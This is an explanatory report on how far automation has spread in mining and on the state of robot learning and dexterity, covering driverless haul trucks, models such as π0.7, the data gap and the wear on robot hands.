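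It is harder to establish whether driverless trucks outperform human drivers. In early tests at Yimin, driverless trucks reached 87% of a human driver's productivity, and Huawei puts the figure for 2024 at 120%. A gain is plausible because driverless trucks lose no time to meals or shift changes. But Huawei is a supplier, and its figure predates the mine's fleet of 100 electric trucks, which started work in May 2025. Electrek's *This mine put 100 autonomous electric haul trucks to work* reports that this fleet moved millions of tons in nearly a year, but that total doesn't show how its productivity compares with that of human drivers.

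Driverless haul trucks have a strong safety record. Trucks using Caterpillar's system had hauled 8.6 billion tonnes by September 2024 without a reported injury, according to Caterpillar's *Cat® MineStar™ Command for hauling manages the autonomous ecosystem*. The trade site Skillings reports that Komatsu claims more than 11.5 billion tonnes and no "system-related" injuries. Both figures come from the manufacturers, and injury counts would not include collisions between trucks with no one aboard. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also find that collision risk has fallen over more than ten years of use, though they examine ways such systems can fail.

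### Why haulage came first

Evans says haul trucks were easier to automate than blasting or maintenance because they repeat the same routes in a controlled place. The routes are also short. Moving Roy Hill's first 250 million tonnes took about 6 million km of driving. At 250 tonnes a load, that is a million round trips of about 6 km each.

The mine operator also owns the roads, so it can keep the public out, put a transmitter on every vehicle and discipline anyone who ignores the rules. A city can't do any of this for a driverless taxi. Remote mines have to fly their drivers in and house them, so each automated truck saves a lot of money.

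So mines succeeded by adapting the site to the machine, much as factories do with industrial arms. The truck is also a special-purpose machine that can only haul. Even so, adoption has been slow. In 2012 Fortescue became the first company to use Caterpillar's system commercially, according to Caterpillar (2026). Evans, in *Australia*, cites a forecast of almost 171,000 mining machines of all kinds worldwide by 2030, and today's driverless trucks would be a few per cent of that total. Cost, regulation and a shortage of skills still hold adoption back, according to Singh (2026), in *Autonomous Mining Equipment*.

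Underground mines lack several of these advantages. Satellite signals do not reach the tunnels, people and machines share narrow passages, and rock can block the way. In early 2026, researchers tested how vehicles handled mixed traffic, blocked tunnels and simulated rockfalls, but only in a test mine in Sweden (Luleå University of Technology's *Major step toward fully autonomous underground mining* (2026)). Li Binghao, a mining researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Evans that underground mines would stay semi-autonomous for the foreseeable future.

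### Explosives and repairs

Charging a blast hole looks simple but has resisted automation for decades. CSIRO's *Blast Hole Charging Automation* describes how it is done underground. A worker attaches a detonator to a primer (a small charge that sets off the main one), puts both on the end of a hose, and feeds the hose into a hole that can be 30 to 60 metres long. Liquid explosive then flows in through the hose. When a ring of holes is full, someone connects the detonator wires. The hose bends, the hole may have partly caved in, and a mistake can be fatal.

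Robots can load explosives into drilled holes, but people still do most of this work. CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, did field work on automating it in 1998, when a vehicle with a hydraulic arm could already help with the hose that carries the explosive. In 2023 the engineering company ABB finished testing a robot that finds the holes and fills them, according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Automated robot charger for underground mines* (2023). The robot attaches the detonator, pushes the hose to the bottom of the hole and pumps in explosive as it pulls the hose back. ABB's *Automated robot charger pilot solution for remote blasting of rock face* describes the robot working 1 km underground in a Swedish zinc mine and moving between holes by remote control. On the surface, the gold miner Newmont has agreed to use a battery-powered robot to load explosives near unstable pit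 walls, Skillings reports.

Driverless trucks still leave mechanics with most of their previous work. Komatsu claims that driverless operation cuts truck maintenance by about 13% and makes tyres and brakes last about 40% longer. Controls, Drives & Automation calls charging "one of few manual processes left in mining", which seems inconsistent with the amount of repair work that remains.

The processing plant also needs heavy repairs. A grinding mill is a rotating drum with thick steel plates bolted inside, and the ore wears them away. To replace them, a crew stops the mill, knocks out bolts that have often seized, and uses a lifting machine to swing the new plates into position. Changing a conveyor belt means cutting the old one, pulling the new one through, and bonding its ends with heat and pressure. These jobs come up only every few months or years, and the condition of the worn parts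 varies each time. A special machine for each job would sit idle nearly all the time, so a general-purpose robot would make sense here if it were strong and skilled enough.

### Legged robots and humanoids

Mines use legged robots mostly for inspection. In July 2026, Mariana Minerals assigned Spot, a four-legged robot, to inspection rounds that people had previously walked at its Utah copper plant (Mining Weekly, 2026). The company says its mine will be the first to demonstrate "end-to-end autonomy", but Spot's role is inspection. A four-legged robot shown at a Chinese mining fair in September followed set routes and adjusted its steps around obstacles. In May, DEEP Robotics used a robot with wheels on its legs in a rescue exercise in a mine tunnel (Zhang, 2026, *China to accelerate AI, robot use in high-risk coal mines*).

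Robots are useful for inspecting parts of a mine where people may not go. At Chile's El Teniente copper mine, a robot enters tunnels that are closed to workers because they have no roof support yet, according to Mining Digital's *How are Robotics Transforming the Mining Industry?*. After a blast, mines often decide when to send people back in by estimating how long the fumes take to clear. Penn State's *Robotic Assessment of Post-Blast Conditions in Confined Underground Mining Environments* (2026) proposes a small robot that would measure the air instead. Inspection robots like these have to carry sensors and avoid getting stuck, but they don't have to do manual work such as loosening bolts.

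Robots that do physical work underground are usually arms or specialized vehicles. The Changzhou government describes robots for coal mines that spray concrete onto tunnel walls, build airtight seals and sort rock. Their main components are certified for use where gas could explode, and a humanoid would need the same certification to work there.

Public reports show no humanoid doing regular production work in a mine by early December 2026. The nearest candidate comes from CASBOT, a Chinese maker of humanoids with five-fingered hands. It is developing humanoids for underground work with several mining groups, according to KrASIA's *China's Casbot bags funding to build humanoid bots for tough industrial work*, and has a joint venture with two of them in Shandong. *中科慧灵：把具身智能落地的答案写进地下一千米* (具身研习社, 2026) presents the venture's "embodied miners" as the link between drilling, charging, loading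 and crushing. But most of the equipment in this promotional article is specialized machinery, such as drilling rigs, a charging arm and loaders, and the article gives neither output figures nor the number of robots.

Chinese policy may change this. In May 2026, two government bodies started pilots to check the safety and reliability of mining robots in seven kinds of work, including tunnelling and transport (Asian Metal, *China launches pilot verification for mining robots*, 2026). A plan in August called for robots to take over hazardous posts in coal mines. Neither the pilots nor the plan requires humanoid robots. In South Africa, Sibanye-Stillwater is still exploring whether robots could mine gold below 3,000 metres (Peyper, *Sibanye-Stillwater explores AI and robotics to unlock ultra-deep gold*, 2026).

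### Who still works at an automated mine

Automation mainly replaces truck drivers. A truck that runs day and night needs roughly four drivers, allowing for shifts and time off, so Roy Hill's 78 trucks would have needed about 300. On the same assumption, the 3,832 trucks in GlobalData's count replace about 15,000 drivers worldwide.

At Newmont's Boddington gold mine in Western Australia, many former drivers and drill operators now supervise the machines on screens in a control room, while others left rather than retrain. Sharon Parker, who studies technology and work, warned Evans that people in such jobs can become complacent and fail to notice when the automation goes wrong.

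The site still needs mechanics, electricians, tyre fitters, welders, excavator operators, blasting crews, surveyors, geologists and people to run the plant. A remote camp also needs cooks and cleaners. Evans gives no before-and-after headcount for any mine, but according to Mining Magazine, census data show that automation has had little net effect on the workforce of Australia's mining communities, partly because production kept growing. An Australian skills body expects the number of truck drivers to fall by more than 10% by 2028, and the number of welders and flame cutters as well.

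The El Teniente copper mine still sends thousands of workers underground, according to Mining Weekly's *Codelco plans to speed up automation after copper mine collapse*. Its owner, Codelco, wants remote-controlled and automated machines to replace people at the front line, and the union leader there says workers largely agree because rock bursts have become harder to predict. In October 2026, Codelco began a five-year programme with the equipment maker Normet to develop such machines (AZoMining's *Codelco and Normet Partner to Accelerate Autonomous Underground Mining Technologies* (2026)). People still do much more of the work at El Teniente than in Timothy B. Lee's imaginary mine, where they do only the last 1%.

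## How do robots learn manual tasks, and does the skill carry over to new ones?

A seized bolt or a tangled pile of parts is different every time, so a robot that only repeats programmed motions can't handle it. Robot makers now train models for this work, mostly on recordings of people steering a robot through the task. π0.7, one of the strongest published models, often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it trained on. On new tasks, or on known tasks with an unfamiliar robot, it succeeds between 60% and 80% of the time. Companies that use such models still tend to record new demonstrations for each job.

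### From web pictures to motor commands

π0.7 is a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Its maker is Physical Intelligence, an American company whose models run on other companies' robots. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, explain how they built it.

They began with Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on text and images. It could not move an arm, but it could recognise everyday objects and make sense of a phrase like "the largest plate", so it did not have to learn these things from the robot recordings.

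To record a demonstration for training, a person operates the robot remotely while a computer logs the camera images and the position of every joint many times a second. Training adjusts a neural network, called the policy, until it outputs roughly what the operator did next, given the images, joint positions and instruction at one moment. In symbols, training raises the average of log π(*a* | *o*, *c*), where π is the policy, *a* is the operator's movements, *o* is what the cameras and joint sensors recorded, and *c* is the instruction.

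The movements come from a second, smaller network, the "action expert", which takes the larger network's internal signals as input. It has 860 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), compared with four billion in the Gemma part, and its small size makes it fast. NVIDIA's GR00T and Figure's Helix, both models for humanoids, also pair a vision-language model with a faster network for movement.

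While the robot works, the model receives images from up to four cameras, including some from the past few seconds, and the position of every joint. It outputs a *chunk* of 50 small movements, or one second of motion on a robot that takes 50 commands a second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before a new chunk, computed from fresh images, replaces the rest. The model therefore revises its plan two or three times a second. In between, a simple controller keeps pushing each joint towards its latest target. Ai and colleagues also trained the model to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds, so that the arm moves smoothly until the next chunk arrives.

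For long jobs, another model of the same design splits "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door". An image generator can then draw what the cameras should see a few seconds later. The picture shows how the gripper should hold the handle, which the written step doesn't specify.

### Turning noise into a movement

Suppose a mug stands between the gripper and a spoon, and half the operators steer the gripper around the mug on the left and half on the right. A network that learns to output the average of these demonstrations will steer into the mug.

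*Flow matching* avoids this. The network starts with a chunk of random numbers and shifts them, in a few rounds, into a movement that an operator might have made. To train it, engineers take a demonstrated chunk *a* and a chunk of random noise *z*, and blend them:

*x* = (1 − *s*)*z* + *sa*

Here *s* runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the real movement). The network receives *x*, *s* and the camera images, and learns to predict *a* − *z*, the direction from the noise to the movement. When the robot is working, there is no *a* to blend in, so the network starts from pure noise, predicts a direction, moves a fifth of the predicted distance, and predicts again from there. π0.7 does this five times per chunk. For a robot with two six-joint arms and two grippers, it adjusts 700 numbers together, 14 for each of the 50 moments.

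The random start determines whether the arm goes left or right around the mug, and few starts lead to a path in between. *Diffusion*, the method behind many image generators, works in much the same way. A diffusion network learns to remove noise from an example a little at a time.

A model trained on a whole dataset also averages across operators, some of whom are slow or careless. Ai and colleagues labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. At run time, they prompt the model for a fast, top-quality performance without mistakes. To test the labels, they trained eight models on recordings of laundry folding, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the data, each with and without labels. The models trained with labels kept improving as lower-quality recordings were added, while those trained without labels could get worse.

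### Why small mistakes grow

Demonstrations mostly show what a skilled operator does when things are going well. If the robot's gripper ends up a centimetre too far to the left, the camera images no longer quite match any in the recordings. The next movement is then likely to be worse, which takes the robot even further from the recorded situations.

Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step while the robot is still in familiar situations, and *T* the number of steps in the task. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the robot out of familiar situations and every later step is a mistake too. A first mistake at step 1 then leads to *T* mistakes in total, one at step 2 leads to *T* − 1, and so on. Multiplying each count by ε and adding them up gives about ε*T*²/2. The classic bound for plain imitation is a little looser, at ε*T*². With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, that bound allows an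 average of up to 10 mistakes per task.

Engineers can address this problem by recording what the robot should do after its own mistakes. They let the robot run on its current policy, a person shows it the right movement wherever it goes wrong, and the next round of training includes these corrections. If the robot can recover straight away, one mistake doesn't lead to others, and the bound on mistakes falls to ε*T*, or 0.1 in the same example. Doubling the length of the task doubles this bound but quadruples the bound for plain imitation.

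These are worst cases, and a robot that misses a towel can often just try again. But real tasks are much longer than 100 steps. Some of π0.7's kitchen tasks take up to five minutes, which is 15,000 commands at 50 a second. If the robot plans a chunk of commands twice a second, it makes only about 600 decisions in that time, so it has fewer chances to drift. Even so, ε = 0.001 would allow 0.6 mistakes per task with corrections. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on moments when a person had taken over from the robot and on recordings of earlier models failing.

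### Practice on real robots and in simulation

In *reinforcement learning*, the robot attempts the task by itself, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes the movements that led to good scores more likely. The robot can therefore become faster or more reliable than the people who demonstrated the task. But this is slow on a real robot, because each attempt takes as long as the task itself and someone usually has to reset the objects before the next one, for example by crumpling a folded shirt.

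Physical Intelligence had earlier used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. It then included recordings of the specialists at work in the training data for π0.7, a general model. π0.7 matched the specialists on all these tasks without any extra training on them, and it folded more laundry and built more boxes per hour. When Ai and colleagues left out recordings of robots working autonomously, the model did worse on every task. A general model can therefore learn skills that specialists acquired through practice, but in this case Physical Intelligence had to train the specialists first.

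Simulation makes practice much faster and safer, since a computer can run thousands of copies of a simulated robot at once and a fall breaks nothing. This works well for walking because a walking robot touches the world only with its feet, on mostly firm ground, and its makers know the size and weight of every part. It rarely matters if a foot lands a few millimetres off. Engineers also vary the friction and weights at random in the simulation so that the policy can handle different real floors.

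Handling objects is much harder to simulate. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, says handling objects depends on shifting contacts between edges and surfaces, tiny changes in the shape of materials, and friction from microscopic roughness. These are extremely hard to measure or model accurately. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, so a simulation can look realistic and still teach the robot a grip that fails. This helps explain why humanoids could dance and do backflips at shows before they could reliably pick parts out of a bin.

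### New rooms, new robots and new tasks

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In 14 scenarios the robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying objects away or cleaning up a spill. It did much better than the company's two previous models. It could also follow instructions that went against its training. The training recordings always showed rubbish going into the bin and dishes into a tub, but π0.7 coped when asked to do the reverse, which the older models struggled to do.

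In one test, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier than the robots in the laundry recordings. Its training included no laundry data from the UR5e pair. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who had also never folded shirts with those arms. Operators of the smaller robots tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better.

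The operators would probably have improved with practice, and on average they completed slightly more of the task (90.9% against 85.6%). Still, a skill that people had demonstrated only on small robots carried over to a very different one. That could save a lot of money, because demonstrations are cheaper to record on light arms than on heavy industrial ones.

Results on new tasks were more mixed. π0.7 could do some short ones straight away, such as pressing down the plunger of a French press or scooping rice into a cooker. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply told to, so a person had to coach it through the steps with spoken instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The researchers then used these instructions to train the part of the system that chooses the steps, and afterwards the robot did such tasks alone about as well as it had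 with a coach. If this works in factories, a worker could teach a robot a new job by talking to it, though coaching probably works only when the model can already make each movement.

It is also hard to say how new these tasks were. Ai and colleagues concede that their dataset is so large that it may contain related skills, and similar appliances did appear in human videos and outside datasets. The tests were mostly household tasks with two-jaw grippers, which are very different from working with seized bolts or close-fitting metal parts. A robot that fails one time in five also needs frequent help.

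### Google's models and an outside benchmark

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports how well the company's earlier vision-language-action model generalises. The model scored 0.83 on tests similar to its training, 0.81 when things looked different, 0.76 with new instructions, 0.70 on new tasks and only 0.54 on tests that required new movements. These are progress scores, which give partial credit for unfinished tasks, so the rates of complete success may well be lower.

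This pattern fits how such models learn. They learn what objects look like and what instructions mean from pictures and text on the web, but they have to learn movement largely from robot data, which is much scarcer.

Google released a successor in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents it as a model for controlling the whole body "from feet to fingertips". *Gemini Robotics 2*, a blog post by the software vendor eesel AI, reports Google's own results. With a two-fingered gripper, the robot succeeded at precise insertion 89.6% of the time. With a five-fingered hand, it succeeded 40% of the time on a task with a ziplock bag and 36% on a task that involved screwing in a part while keeping it aligned. Google acknowledged that "multi-finger dexterous manipulation remains challenging". These figures may already be out of date, because *Gemini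 Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new version in November with better dexterity, reliability and safety.

Physical Intelligence and Google both tested their own models on tasks they chose. A result from another company suggests that a model can look much weaker on tests its maker didn't design. π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, scored 20.5% on a public benchmark called MolmoSpaces, according to Multiverse Computing figures relayed by a news feed, AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. Multiverse makes compressed versions of AI models, and its version of π0.5, which is 60% smaller, scored 30.8%. Multiverse therefore has a reason to make the original look weak, and π0.5 is an old model by now.

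### What customers still have to do

In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began letting other companies train its latest models on their own data and run them over the internet. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes what the first users did. One of them, Actor, uses a driverless wheel loader in Utah to scoop material into a dump truck on a commercial job. People still do this kind of loading at most open-pit mines.

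Another user, Almond, makes a two-armed robot called Axol and eventually wants it to build itself. After four days of work with the service, Axol could remove the rough edges from spacers that go into its own assembly. That is one small step in building a robot, but it took much less time than the four months AgiBot's first workstation took. The two jobs may differ a lot in difficulty, though, and Physical Intelligence gives no success rate for Axol.

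The obstacles differed from job to job, such as a garment that was inside out or a part that landed in the wrong position, but the companies dealt with them in much the same way. They recorded demonstrations, trained the model, tested it on the robot, and used the failures to decide what to record next. So the general model shortens the work of teaching a robot a new job but doesn't eliminate it. Some users also had trouble with their network connections, which matters when a distant computer sends the robot its movements.

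Tesla seems to be further behind. Lambert reports that its Optimus robots can't yet handle generalised tasks.

### A hundred thousand years of data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, argues that robots lack the volume of data that made language models work. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robot training needs video paired with the robot's motor commands, and the largest such dataset he knew of in August 2025 held about one year's worth. At that rate of collection, he writes, a general-purpose robot would take 100,000 years to arrive. He repeated the argument in January in an interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

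Goldberg takes the 100,000-year figure from Kevin Black, a Physical Intelligence researcher and one of π0.7's authors, so people on both sides of the debate use it. Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but questions how soon.

The rate of collection can increase, however. The data-collection centre in Cixi expects to record about 90 useful hours a day with 40 robots. That adds up to nearly four years of data every year, almost four times the largest dataset in Goldberg's account. Reaching 100,000 years of data within a decade would take about 2,700 such centres, with just over 100,000 robots. This would be very expensive, since the centre in Cixi also needs people to operate its robots, but robot makers may build about half that many humanoids in 2026 alone.

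It is also unclear whether robots need as much data as language models did. π0.7 got its knowledge of objects and words from Gemma, so it needed robot data mainly to learn movement. Variety also seems to matter more than volume. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied 20% of the robot data, the model did substantially worse on new tasks than when they removed a random 20%. A thousand hours in a thousand different kitchens may therefore be more useful than many thousands of hours at one workstation.

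### Where more data could come from

Goldberg's solution is to put robots to work on narrow jobs and save the data they record. Waymo does this with driverless taxis, and Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, does it with parcel-sorting machines. Over four years, Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data while sorting more than 100 million packages. That is 200,000 hours of data, according to a seminar notice from MIT's LIDS laboratory, or about 500 packages an hour. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, so their failure rate is below 1%, much lower than π0.7's on new tasks.

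Sorting parcels gives robots practice with varied objects, but the movement is nearly the same every time. Goldberg expects companies to expand from one skill to the next, as Ambi did from sorting packages to stacking them. He says stacking is very different from sorting, so companies can reach some quite different tasks this way. But stacking parcels is still far from connecting a cable, and a company has to find profitable work for its robots at every stage, when such jobs are already scarce.

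To make robots reliable enough for paid work, Goldberg recommends combining learned models with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering". For example, a learned model might choose where to grip a parcel, while ordinary geometry gives the joint angles and a planning program finds a path that avoids collisions. Engineers can test and repair each part separately, which they can't do with a single large network. Goldberg has a financial interest in this approach, but the record of Ambi's machines supports it. Even π0.7 uses conventional controllers to drive the robot's joints and geometry to convert a gripper position into joint angles.

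There is far more video of people than robot data. YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of it, by Goldberg's estimate, and much of it shows people cooking, folding and stacking. But flat video doesn't record exactly how fingers and objects moved in three dimensions, let alone how hard the fingers pressed. Goldberg does not expect anyone to solve this in the foreseeable future.

Developers are using video anyway. π0.7's training data included video that people filmed from their own point of view. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026), the Praxis-1 model from Runway, a New York company known for its video generators, learns mainly from video of tasks filmed by an onlooker and hardly depends on teleoperated demonstrations. The idea is that a model that can predict what comes next in a video has already learned much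 about how objects move, and only needs to convert this into motor commands. If Praxis-1 performs as well as models that learned from demonstrations, Goldberg's estimate of the gap will look much too high.

### General AI models at the controls

Another reply to Goldberg is that general AI models can supply much of the intelligence a robot needs. They already do some of the planning. In an example from Google's *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence*, the company's general model is given a list of commands a robot can carry out, such as finding an object or moving the gripper. Asked to get a banana into a bowl, it writes two programs. In one, the robot carries the banana to the bowl. In the other, it lifts the banana, slides the bowl underneath and lets go. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a model for more demanding jobs that interprets video,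 decides which tools to use and coordinates several robots.

A program produced by this kind of planning can include an instruction to grasp the banana, but other software has to do the hard part, which is working out how to close the gripper without crushing it.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that this gap will close. He reasons that an AI able to do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, so it could run a robot too. He points out that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and later used remote control for underwater construction and surgery. The machines were good enough for skilled work as long as a skilled person controlled them.

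Binder's claim is close to true by definition, because teleoperating a robot is a remote job. It is less clear whether AI will learn that job at about the same time as other remote jobs, and so far it hasn't. General models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while a leading robot model fails one time in five when folding a shirt with unfamiliar arms. Experienced people failed just as often on their first attempts, though, so part of the difficulty probably lies in the arms and grippers, and better AI would only partly make up for their limits.

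Specialised training also still seems to help. Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026) reports that a robotics model Amazon announced in December beat several general models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on some visual tasks in Amazon's own tests. Those tests measure how well a model interprets visual input, where general models should be strongest. If general models still trail there, they are unlikely to replace specialised robot models soon, though they could well take over more of the planning.

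## How good are robot hands, and how good must they be?

A robot with a simple two-fingered gripper can now plug in most common connectors about nine times in ten, if it can both see and measure force. The best five-fingered hands have as many joints as a human hand, but they tend to wear out within weeks or months in steady industrial work. They also have far less sense of touch than human hands, and roboticists disagree about how much that matters.

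### Plugging in a network cable

People still do much of the cable work in data centres. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) describes racks with less than a millimetre between neighbouring cables, where even cleaning one connector can disturb the others. These data centres have to run more than 99.99% of the time, so they can be down for less than an hour a year. In 2026 the robotics software company Intrinsic ran a competition on wiring server trays. Yadu, in *AI for Industry Challenge*, described it as ranging from inserting connectors to "complete cable handling".

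Before inserting a plug, the robot has to find it and bring it to the socket, which may be harder than the insertion itself. The cable bends and twists as the robot moves it, and Intrinsic's *About the challenge* gives this as one reason the job is so hard to automate. *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026) reports that a robot assembled ribbon cables correctly in 67 of 80 attempts. In separate tests of each stage, it lined up the cable in 43 of 50 attempts and inserted it in 49 of 50.

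A plug held crooked in the gripper will enter the socket crooked. The plug can also slide or turn when it meets resistance, and the gripper may hide this movement from the camera. A person feels the faint vibration of a slipping object and squeezes harder.

Next comes control of force. An ordinary industrial arm pushes as hard as it can to reach the position its program specifies, which could bend the pins of a jammed plug. Engineers can instead make the arm behave like a spring:

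*F* = *k*Δ*x*

Here Δ*x* is the distance between the plug and its target, *k* is the stiffness and *F* is the force on the plug. A plug stuck 1 mm short of its target presses with 50 N, roughly the weight of 5 kg, if *k* is 50,000 newtons per metre, but with only 1 N if *k* is 1,000. In *ContactDP*, Xing, Yao and colleagues (2026) made their arm stiff sideways, to keep the plug in line, and soft in the direction of the push.

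Their connectors have a clearance of a few hundredths of a millimetre and fit only one way round. A camera can guide the plug close to the socket, but the robot has to make the last correction by touch. To record demonstrations, the robot pressed the plug against the socket and shifted it sideways until the resistance dropped, a sign that it had found the opening. The policy trained on these recordings succeeded 40.0% to 70.4% of the time with a camera alone. A force sensor in the wrist raised this to 87.4% to 93.2%, and touch sensors in the fingers raised it to 95.8% to 100%.

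If the plug misses, the robot has to notice, back off and try something different. *Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) left these decisions to OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra, without training it for the task. The model read camera images and force and touch measurements, followed written advice on how to interpret them, and chose each small movement. It took seconds to decide, and contact can change within hundredths of a second, so a simpler controller limited the force between decisions. The robot made 136 of 150 insertions across 15 types of connector, including nine out of ten with a network plug. The failures came from plugs slipping in the gripper and camera images that were too coarse.

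However, the robot took an average of 273 seconds to insert a network plug, which a technician can do in a few seconds. About 91% of that time went to observation and reasoning. A faster version of the model, with a memory of earlier attempts, cut the time for a power plug from 315 seconds to 96. Each trial also began with the plug in the gripper and the arm in front of the socket, so the robot skipped the stage at which the ribbon-cable robot failed most.

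These rates are still too low for most factories. *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (2026) reports a 92.8% success rate across five connectors and concludes that industry needs close to 100%. At 92.8%, a robot connecting 1,000 sockets would leave about 70 for someone to fix.

### Robot hands beside the human hand

All of these results came from robots without humanlike hands. For comparison with the human hand, Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026) lists models that makers showed at or around a Shanghai AI conference in July. *单只成本超6000美元，只能用6周！马斯克也解不开的机器人灵巧手到底难在哪？* (谢 and 赵, 2026) describes how such hands work and fail. The figures on human touch come from Brooks's *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), and those on working life come mostly from Yicai's *人形机器人的寿命短板* (2026).

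| | Human hand | Robot hands |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | 20 to 24, depending on how one counts | About 6 in common cheap hands, 20 to 22 in many advanced ones, 42 in the most complex |
| Touch | About 17,000 receptors, some 1,000 of them at each fingertip | From 18 sensors to just over 300 sensing points, some with a camera in each fingertip |
| Grip force | Typically 400 to 500 N for a man | Up to 500 N, according to one maker |
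| Weight | About 400 g | 290 g with the motors elsewhere, 740 g with motors inside, and often more |
| Speed on a network plug | A few seconds | About 24 seconds of movement, plus four minutes of observing and thinking (two-fingered gripper) |
| Working life | Decades, with healing | 300,000 to 500,000 grasps for leading simple hands |

The robot figures for joints, force and weight come largely from makers, and no single hand has the best value in every row. Still, robot hands now fall short of human hands much more in touch and working life than in number of joints.

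### Where to put the motors

A hand with 20 independent joints needs about 20 motors, and there is little room for them. One solution is *direct drive*, which puts a small motor at each joint. This gives precise control because little is lost between motor and finger, but it makes the hand heavy, and the motors heat up in the confined space. Gasgoo gives the example of Linker's O30, which has 20 motors and weighs 740 g.

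*Tendon* hands have their motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cords, much as human muscles do, so the hand itself can be light and have many joints. Tesla's has 25 degrees of freedom, according to 谢 and 赵. But the cords are hard to route through the wrist, and they stretch with use.

A third design, popular in China last year, moves the fingers with rigid rods driven by motors in the palm. These *linkage* hands are cheaper and tougher, but the palm holds only a few motors, so the fingers can't move as independently.

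Simple mechanics explains much of the wear. If a fingertip 8 cm from the knuckle presses with 10 N, the torque at the knuckle is 0.8 newton-metres. The teeth of a gear with a 5 mm radius must then carry 160 N, sixteen times the force at the fingertip, on a surface a few millimetres wide. A small motor is fast but weak, so it needs several such gears in a row, and if the finger bumps into a shelf, the shock passes back through all of them.

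A tendon faces a similar load. Running over a pulley with a radius of 8 mm, it has to pull with 100 N to produce the same 10 N at the fingertip. If the cord stretches by 1 mm, the finger is off by about 7 degrees and its tip by a full centimetre, unless a sensor at the joint lets the controller correct for it. Friction makes matters worse. When a cord slides around bends that add up to an angle θ (in radians), the pull at the far end is:

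*T*₂ = *T*₁*e*^(−μθ)

If the friction coefficient is 0.1 and the cord's bends add up to half a turn, friction removes about 27% of the motor's pull before it reaches the finger. It also frays the cord and makes the motor's torque a poor guide to how hard the finger is pressing.

### Weeks of work

Dong Qinpeng, who leads robot development at the warehouse robot company Geek+, told Yicai that simpler robot hands last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, and that a picking robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day. At that rate, a simpler hand would last between one and two months. Dong's lifespan figure does not cover hands with many joints.

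Another robot company told Yicai that hands from Inspire Robots, a leading Chinese maker, broke after lifting 5 kg about 50 times. Inspire called this an isolated case and said its hands had survived up to a million cycles under load in tests. Both could be true, since a test rig repeats one controlled motion while a warehouse robot grabs boxes at awkward angles. The hands cost less than 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) a pair.

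More expensive hands don't necessarily last longer. In National Business Daily's *十几万元的灵巧手寿命最多几个月 业界如何打破不耐用“魔咒”？* (2026), Zhang Zhengtao, chairman of the hand maker Zhongke Huisi, says that hands with many joints and touch sensing cost more than 100,000 yuan and last from a few weeks to two or three months in continuous industrial work. He has a reason to stress the problem, because his company is promoting a tendon that a technician can replace in three minutes, but his figures agree with those from other companies. An industry insider told 谢 and 赵 that the lifespan of linkage hands had increased from half a month to two or three months within a year.

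Two-fingered grippers mostly avoid this problem. Dong says their working life is basically fine, but they can't pick up everything in a warehouse with a million different products. Geek+ chose a three-fingered hand as a compromise, partly because it leaves more room for sturdy motors and wiring.

### Tesla's trouble with hands

Tesla has run into the same difficulties, despite having more money and engineers than most hand makers. LatePost, a Chinese outlet cited by 谢 and 赵, reported that Optimus hands lasted six weeks in training on parcel sorting and cost more than $6,000 each. It also reported that replacement parts for one working robot cost nearly $100,000 a year. Replacing both hands every six weeks would alone cost about $104,000 a year, so perhaps the robots did not work all year or one hand wore out faster than the other.

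According to insiders cited in Gizmodo's *Tesla Wants to Build 20,000 Optimus Robots a Week* (2026), workers must manually fit over 100 screws and other small parts into each hand and forearm. Some of the touch sensors were also unreliable, so Tesla has put them in a "sensing glove" that a technician can replace without changing the whole hand. Tesla plans to use the glove on next year's model.

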